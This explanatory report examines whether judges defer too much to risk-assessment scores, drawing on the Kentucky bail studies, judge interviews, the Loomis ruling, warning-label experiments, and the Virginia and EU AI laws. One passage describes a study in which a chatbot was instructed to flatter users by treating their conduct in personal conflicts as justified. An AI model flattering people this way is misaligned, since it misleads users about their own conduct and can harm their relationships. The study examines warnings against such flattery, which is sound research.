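Before the law, judges were already more lenient with people just below the upper cutoff than with people just above it. They could hear "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the upper group, and more people in the upper group had felony convictions. After the law, only the lower group had a recommendation, and the gap in release without money bail grew by 6.2 percentage points. Among people with a score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

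However, the law also made it mandatory to discuss the previously optional risk level, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had not heard the levels before. To estimate how many such judges there were, Albright used the lower cutoff, where people on both sides had the same recommendation. The gap there should have grown only if more judges were hearing the levels. Before the law, it was 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges had already heard the level in about 80% of cases.

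This lets her calculate that, at the upper cutoff, the word "moderate" could have had an effect of at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). If a fifth of judges were hearing it for the first time, it would account for up to 1.6 points of the change, leaving at least 4.6 for the recommendation. Her final estimate is that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40% in marginal cases. An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) put the increase at 50%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, also uses the older figure.

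Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The 2-point change at the lower cutoff could easily be due to chance, so the true share of judges who already heard the levels could be well above or below 80%. If only half of them did, the same calculation would not rule out that the recommendation had no effect at the upper cutoff.

People with 0 points who were charged with misdemeanors provide better evidence. Judges could tell that they were low-risk without being told their risk level, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

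### Who gets the blame

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. When police rearrest someone a judge released without money bail, the public sees an apparent mistake, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. With the law in place, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

A simplified version of her model shows how a recommendation could change a decision. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that money bail would keep a defendant in jail, and gives that outcome a weight of 1 for how bad it would be. The judge also thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant will get into trouble if released, and gives the blame the judge would face a weight of 2. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.5 for money bail and 0.6 for release, so the judge chooses the lower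 number and sets money bail. If a recommendation lowers the weight of blame to 1.5, the result for release falls to 0.45, and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 30%.

Albright did not measure blame, and other explanations also fit her results. Some judges may have felt they should do what the legislature asked, and others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for doing otherwise. Judges may also have learned something about risk from the law, since "moderate" has no fixed meaning and legislators evidently thought moderate-risk defendants were safe enough to release. But that can't explain the change for people with 0 points, whose low risk was already obvious. None of these explanations requires judges to think of a 12-question checklist as intelligent.

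Albright describes a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which suggests that official advice can influence judges even when it is wrong. The researchers looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences that judges imposed, even though the errors came from human arithmetic. Guidelines are not risk scores, but this study comes closer to a test for automation bias than the trials in Dane County and Utah, because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong.

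There is also evidence that judges worry about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their view of the tool's accuracy probably did not change in those few weeks. But a judge who became stricter before an election would also agree more often with recommendations to detain, so the study is better evidence that judges fear blame than that scores protect them from it.

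Officials can also get into trouble for departing from a score. Albright mentions Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

### Different effects for Black and white defendants

If recommendations work by protecting judges from criticism, they may work less well where judges expect more of it. In the 2024 version of her paper, Albright found that the law helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Before it took effect, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail. The recommendation raised these rates by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. White defendants gained more even when she compared people with the same number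 of risk points.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the gap shrank by 75%, and what remained could be due to chance. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants in their cases responded less, by about 4 points for each additional 10 percentage points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the evidence for this is weak. When she controlled for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's response and the race of the defendants was no longer statistically significant. Judges in cities may have responded less for some other reason. She also left the analysis of race out of the 2025 version.

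### How the effect faded

Albright's data end in June 2013. An earlier study of the same law by Megan Stevenson followed its effects for longer. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. She said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

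The law also changed who had to pay bail more than it changed who stayed in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organization, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many people released without money bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway.

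Judges may have lost faith in the tool after seeing people with low scores get arrested again. They can also lose their protection from blame, for example if officials stop defending the policy. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, links the decline in Kentucky to falling support from the bureaucracy.

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the nationally developed PSA, but by 2016 the effect of the recommendations was still less than half its original size. If judges had mainly cared about how good the tool was, the switch might have revived that effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows what would have happened if Kentucky had kept the old checklist.

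### What judges say about their own decisions

Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, or 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one court. All four courts used regression-based tools like the PSA, though in three of them the tools also counted facts such as employment or education.

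Judges said they relied on scores most when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, described running into court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the score. Judge Williams doubted the accuracy of the interviews behind her county's scores, but still found very high and very low scores useful.

Some judges did think the tools predicted well. Judge Miller, like some participants in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, trusted the score because of the data, which he described as vast. He called the score "more accurate than your gut" and advised following it for anyone whom a judge was going to release on a promise. But if a judge was already going to release the defendant, following a low score would not have changed the decision.

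Judges were more skeptical of scores when the charge was serious. Esthappan watched Judge Garcia handle six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, police had arrested a man for felony battery involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine. His lawyer pointed to his low score, but Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, explaining that the charge outweighed the score.

Garcia had good reason to look beyond the score, since it did not account for the weapon. But a serious charge doesn't necessarily mean someone is likely to be arrested again, so she may have been responding to how bad the alleged crime was.

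She also rejected a recommendation of strict conditions or electronic monitoring in a minor case. She told Esthappan that the defendant was a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. In both cases she seems to have gone by the charge. A judge like this will appear to defer to the tool whenever the score fits her opinion of the crime.

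Several judges also talked about their reputations. In one county they had a "newspaper rule", which was to avoid decisions that could put them in the next day's paper. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted in jail. Many hearings began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they routinely said they were ruling "despite" it.

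Hall's admission leaves open whether he deferred to the score. If he had already decided to release the defendant and then mentioned the score to calm the victim, he did not defer to it. But if he would have been afraid to release the defendant without a score to point to, the score changed his decision, and he deferred to it even if he didn't believe it.

A national survey that Esthappan cites also suggests that judges sometimes go along with a tool they don't fully believe. In this 2019 survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. A simpler explanation for the difference may be that a judge can think a score is too high and still agree with the recommended conditions.

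Interviews can show which reasons judges consider acceptable, and sometimes which ones they find embarrassing. Hall had little to gain by saying he used scores as an excuse, which makes his account more believable. But interviews can't show what a judge would have done without the score. People don't always notice when a number has influenced them, so a judge who says she ignores middling scores may still be anchored by them. Judges can also be wrong about what a tool achieves, as Hanson was when he expected effects from the PSA that the Dane County trial did not find.

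The 27 interviews also can't show how common each reason is. Judges who agreed to talk about risk scores may have stronger opinions about them than those who refused, and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience.

### Tools that people ignored

An official tool doesn't always influence judges. In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing checklist that its legislature had ordered ten years earlier. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges there and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the checklist. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

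The checklist adds up points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions, for a total between 0 and 18. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. Critics argued that the tool would reinforce racial bias, and the state's sentencing commission responded by removing the most controversial parts. Judges now see only a small box with the words "Additional Information" if the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" if the defendant is in between.

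"Additional Information" means the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background, which might help her decide whether he is suitable for an alternative sentence. The same words appear for people at both ends of the scale, so she can't tell from the box whether the defendant is unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

Pruss gives three reasons why judges ignored the tool: counties already had their own habits about when to order background reports, the commission had removed much of what the tool originally showed, and judges did not receive good information about it. She argues that distrust of algorithms can't explain the judges' behavior, because even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she adds that none of the judges wanted to change how they ordered reports.

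Pruss contacted 86 judges, and only 17% agreed to take part. She thinks those who did probably knew more about risk assessment than most judges. Her account fits the commission's initial analysis, which found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

Pennsylvania's tool was backed by law, as Kentucky's recommendations were. But it gave judges neither a usable prediction nor an excuse for a lenient sentence. If police arrest someone after a judge has given him probation, she can hardly defend her decision by citing a recommendation to order a report.

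Accurate predictions aren't enough to get people to use a tool, either. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) report giving public defenders new software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had said they were very interested in it, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing.

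The lawyers did not want to change their routines and doubted the software would help enough to justify the change. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate than their intuition. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust. Abrams and colleagues present the experiment as a warning that lawyers may adopt predictive AI more slowly than many people expect.

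The experiment involved public defenders rather than judges, and the software predicted what a court would do, not whether a defendant would reoffend. The defenders also had to choose to use it, whereas a judge often finds the score already in the file. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how judges would treat a score labeled "AI", but it shows that people can ignore an accurate and technically advanced tool.

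### Would the word "AI" change the blame?

Official backing explains the Kentucky results better than apparent intelligence does, since judges became more lenient when the law changed but the formula did not. Elsewhere the two explanations are harder to separate. Judge Miller seemed to think the tool predicted well, and a judge can both trust a score and welcome the protection it offers.

Following a score for protection from blame also differs from automation bias as De-Arteaga and colleagues define it. A judge who notices that Keller's drug charge was dropped, but follows the score anyway because nobody will blame her for it, is making a choice rather than an error of attention. Telling her that the tool is only a checklist would not change her reasons, and neither would telling her that it is AI, unless the label affected how much protection the tool gave her.

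Calling a tool "AI" might better protect a judge from blame when she follows it. If voters think of AI as highly accurate, she may look careful for following it and reckless for overriding it. Albright quotes a school therapist who worried about this after a program had flagged someone as high-risk: "you're just going to let them go?" A judge facing reelection might find it harder to release someone flagged by an "AI" than someone flagged by a worksheet.

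Calling the tool AI might also give a judge less protection from blame. In Kentucky, judges could point to a law passed by elected representatives. A judge who said "I followed the AI" could sound as if she had let a machine do her job, especially to the many people who object to using machines in sentencing and bail. In New York, according to an article that Albright cites, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. They could say this regardless of what anyone called the risk tool.

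The effect could also depend on what the tool recommends. If a judge releases someone on an AI's recommendation and that person commits a new crime, opponents could attack her for relying on the AI, a risk she avoids by keeping the person in jail. She might therefore follow an "AI" more often when it recommends detention and less often when it recommends release. Her overall rate of agreement could stay the same while more defendants went to jail. None of these studies tested this, because none varied what the tool was called or asked the public whom they would blame.

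## Can warnings, procedures and laws prevent undue deference?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) requires a written warning in every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score, partly to keep judges from giving the scores too much weight. Whether a warning can do that depends on why judges defer. It might correct a mistaken belief about a tool's accuracy, but it would have little effect on a judge who follows a score because she is rushed or afraid of blame.

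### The Loomis case

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

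The report with the scores already included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the scores as a reason for ruling out probation.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, keeps the formula secret. At a later hearing, the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores and that they had only reinforced conclusions based on other facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. The judge may have been right, since the report listed 12 earlier arrests. But nobody can observe what they would have decided without a score they have already seen, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to believe that the score made no difference.

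The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must warn them that:

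- Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the facts or calculates the scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
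- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who keeps a defendant out of prison because of a low risk score has used the score to help decide whether the defendant goes to prison. Perhaps the court meant that a score could count only in a defendant's favor, but it did not say so.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. In terms of weight of advice, this would allow a small weight but not a large one. She did not say where the limit lies, and judges can't measure the weight they give a score.

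Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the Supreme Court did not understand COMPAS well. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked but received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

### Does approval undermine the warning?

Legal scholars soon criticized the ruling. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warning would not make judges more skeptical. It objected that the warning mentions "questions" about racial bias but not how serious they are, so judges can't tell how far to discount the scores.

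The comment also argued that widespread endorsement tells judges that the tools are reliable. The Model Penal Code endorsed sentencing based on such evidence, some judges and academics promoted it, and several states required it. The Loomis ruling could have the same effect. A judge who reads the five cautions also knows that the state chose COMPAS, that officials put the score in the report, and that the state's highest court allowed it. Even the court's term for such tools, "evidence-based", sounds like a recommendation. (Abrahamson preferred "research-based or data-based".)

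This is plausible, but the comment offered no direct evidence that a court's approval makes judges trust a tool more. Official backing changed decisions in Kentucky, but perhaps by protecting judges from blame rather than changing their opinion of the tool. The many overrides in Utah and elsewhere contradict the comment's claim that people rarely defy algorithms.

Green (2021) raises a different objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green, who also ran the bail experiments with Chen, argues that the court contradicted itself. It praised risk scores for helping judges make better decisions, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the scores had made no difference. If a score is not allowed to change any decision, judges have no reason to see it.

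The contradiction is narrower than Green suggests, because the court did let scores influence some decisions, such as how closely to supervise someone. But the ruling gives judges an incentive to say that a score did not matter. A judge risks an appeal if she admits that a score tipped a close decision about prison, but is probably safe if she says it confirmed what she already thought. Appeal courts therefore learn little about how much judges defer to scores.

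### Testing the warning

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warning in an experiment with 878 US laypeople who had jury experience. They used 50 past cases and knew whether each defendant had reoffended. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend and decided whether to grant bail, with a machine's prediction as advice.

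The warnings changed participants' estimates and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

One possible reason is that few estimates moved across the threshold for denying bail. Participants may also have based their decisions on things other than risk, such as the seriousness of the charge.

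The researchers then tested the warning under other conditions. They rewrote it in plain language and told participants that machine predictions were not very accurate, but the results were essentially the same. This is evidence against the Harvard comment's first objection, since telling participants more about the tool's weakness did not make the warning work better. Bail decisions also did not change when participants saw the prediction before making their own decision, or when the researchers included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

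Telling participants how their cases had turned out and paying them for correct answers had a small effect that could be due to chance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants became significantly less likely to follow the machine's advice. But the warnings made them reject advice more often when it was closer to the truth.

A warning that lowers deference can still make a judge less accurate. In the earlier example of a judge and a tool that are both typically off by 20 points, a warning that leads the judge to lower the score's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces her accuracy as much as a label that leads her to raise it to 0.8.

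A general warning gives judges a reason to trust all scores less, but it doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong. None of the five cautions would prompt a judge to ask whether Paul Keller's drug charge was still pending. A note to check that pending charges are still open might, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača did not test a warning that specific.

The experiment is good evidence of how laypeople react to the warning's text, but judges might respond differently. They know better how to read cautions in legal documents, and a ruling from their own Supreme Court has authority over them. But they also see the same paragraph in every report that includes a COMPAS score and may soon stop reading it. And because the researchers measured accuracy, the experiment doesn't directly test for automation bias.

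### A warning label on a chatbot

A larger and more recent experiment also found that warnings changed opinions more clearly than behavior. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behavior as reasonable and justified.

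One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner said that the chatbot was "AI, not human". The second said that it was AI and might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that such agreement can harm people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how each of these groups differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

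| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

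The two longer warnings significantly lowered trust and perceived objectivity. No label significantly changed whether participants thought they had been in the right or whether they wanted to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI system without reducing its influence. This is less certain than it sounds, because the effects on trust were small too. The strongest warning lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their belief that they had been in the right by 0.09. The margin of error for the second figure runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so the data don't rule out a meaningful effect on this belief. They do rule out a meaningful improvement in willingness to repair the conflict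 from the strongest warning.

These results apply only partly to judges. Participants talked for eight turns with a chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear about their own behavior. A risk score is a number about someone else, and it doesn't flatter the judge or converse with her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have failed because participants still felt understood and cared for, which judges don't feel when they read a PSA score. If so, warnings might work better for risk scores than for chatbots.

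In both experiments, though, people read a general warning about a system and then had to apply it to one particular piece of advice. Their opinions shifted, but their decisions or intentions did not clearly change. Judges surveyed about the Loomis warning might therefore say it had made them more skeptical even if the sentences they imposed had not changed.

The first banner is also relevant to the effect of the word "AI". Adding it made no detectable difference to trust, but participants probably already knew they were chatting with a machine, so they learned little from it. Judges would be more surprised to learn that their familiar checklist counts as AI.

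### Laws that keep a human in charge

Many laws try to limit deference by requiring a person to make or review the decision. Green collected 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials may use their own judgment, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Each approach assumes something different about how people use a tool's advice. Restricting fully automated decisions makes sense if the danger is that nobody looks at the case. Emphasizing discretion assumes that people who are free to reject bad advice will recognize it. Requiring "meaningful" review is meant to stop people from rubber-stamping a machine's output, on the assumption that they won't do so if they understand the tool and consider all the evidence.

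A Virginia law, *HB 1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), takes the first approach. It requires the judge or other responsible official to make decisions about detention before trial, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, among others, and prohibits basing them "solely" on a recommendation or prediction from an "artificial intelligence-based tool".

The law defines such a tool as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. It lists machine learning models, predictive analytics and decision support systems as examples. This definition is broad enough to cover a program that calculates PSA scores, even though the PSA is a fixed formula that doesn't learn.

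Virginia's own sentencing worksheet is a harder case because a person can fill it in by hand, and a court would have to decide whether the definition covers it. If "machine-based" describes only the word "system", the definition covers any algorithm, and the worksheet would qualify because it turns facts about an offender into a recommendation by fixed steps. If "machine-based" also describes "algorithm", a paper form falls outside the definition, though the same form on a computer might fall inside it. The first reading fits the word "any" and the inclusion of decision support systems. The second fits the law's title, since few people would call a paper checklist artificial intelligence.

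The answer would make little practical difference to a judge, who already decides the sentence herself and can meet the new requirement by considering anything besides the tool's output. Suppose the judge in Keller's case imposes the conditions for risk level 4, even though his lawyer has just told her that the drug charge behind the score no longer exists. If she also glanced at the shoplifting charge, she did not rely "solely" on the score. The law addresses complete delegation to a machine, but automation bias usually involves a person who has the authority to disagree and doesn't notice a reason to.

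Green makes a general criticism of laws that ban fully automated decisions. Courts mostly use algorithms as advice, so a ban changes nothing in the cases that worry people most. It may also encourage agencies to add a token human reviewer to comply.

The Virginia law doesn't require a warning, training, written reasons or a check of the tool's inputs, but it does make the use of a tool subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". This doesn't appear to create new grounds for objecting, though it may encourage defense lawyers to question a score.

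### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override it. The design must also enable these people to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

In criminal justice, the Act's high-risk uses include systems that help law enforcement authorities assess whether someone will offend or reoffend, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses in justice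 to December 2, 2027.

The Act's definition of AI is narrower than Virginia's. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A machine-learning version of RisCanvi would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a point-based checklist would, because people wrote its final rules but derived the points statistically from past cases. A court could therefore avoid the duty to guard against automation bias by using a simpler tool, even though people can over-rely on a checklist too.

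Article 14 is based on the assumption that people who know about a bias can resist it, but the evidence for this is weak. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The students in Skitka's flight simulation also showed the bias, even though they knew that their aid could be wrong.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act makes the companies that supply AI systems responsible for enabling users to be aware of automation bias, though the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the systems. A company can explain the bias in a manual or on the screen, but it can't give more time to a judge who has two minutes per case. Laux and Ruschemeier add that awareness is hard to enforce because it is unclear how a regulator would prove that an official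 lacked it. They propose that technical standards under the Act draw on current research into how people work with AI, and that suppliers and users both bear responsibility.

### Reasons, overrides and inputs

Procedures can change a judge's behavior without changing her beliefs about the tool. One option is to ask judges to form their own view before they see the score, though experiments have produced mixed results on how much this helps.

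Courts can also require judges to give reasons, but the effect depends on what judges must explain. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made following it slightly easier. Loomis requires reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Abrahamson's proposal would make judges explain why the score deserved weight in the case, which is closer to what they should think about. People seem to show less automation bias when they must answer for their decisions. But a judge can still give good reasons for a decision that a score has already shaped.

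Some guidance treats the number of overrides as a sign of real oversight. Wisconsin Supreme Court justices noted that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. According to Green, European guidance warns that decisions may count as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. An override target is easy to check but doesn't measure whether the overrides are right. If 5 of 100 scores contain an error, an official who overrides 10 of the 100 at random will, on average, reject 0.5 wrong scores and 9.5 sound ones.

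Giving the defense access to the inputs is a more direct safeguard. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and the court reasoned that he could have corrected any mistakes. This could catch an error like the one in Keller's record. But because the COMPAS formula is secret, a lawyer who finds a wrong answer can't tell the judge what the score should have been. With the PSA, Keller's lawyer could show that the correct new-arrest score was 2 instead of 4. The safeguard also requires a lawyer at the hearing with time to read the printout. Many defendants in Harris County had no lawyer, and in Utah there was no hearing.

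More information doesn't always help decision-makers. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at catching its errors. Those experiments tested whether information helps people evaluate a model's advice, whereas a defense lawyer has a strong motive to look for mistakes and knows the client's record.

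### Would the public notice rubber-stamping?

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the idea that public criticism might force courts to change if judges approved scores without thinking. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The review was either thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice about a talk on the research.

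Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, this gap disappeared overall. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human reviewer makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Public acceptance therefore does not prevent rubber-stamping, since people may be as satisfied with a judge who barely looks at the file as with one who studies it. They might react differently to a scandal, such as someone jailed because of an obvious clerical error, but most such errors never make the news.

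The finding also suggests that checking a score may do little to protect a judge from blame, since the public may consider her just as fair if she follows it after a quick look. This is an inference, because participants rated fairness and did not say whom they would blame if something went wrong.

Sele and Chugunova (2022) report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that human oversight made people more likely to use automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate.

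Green concludes that governments should stop relying on individual officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why a decision should involve an algorithm. It would also need evidence that officials can oversee the tool effectively and make better decisions with it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

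Chen and colleagues' results suggest that public approval would be the weaker part of this safeguard, because many people would accept a tool as long as a human had the final say. The safeguard would depend mostly on the demand for evidence, which few courts could meet. Even Dane County's randomized trial did not settle whether the PSA improved the commissioner's decisions.
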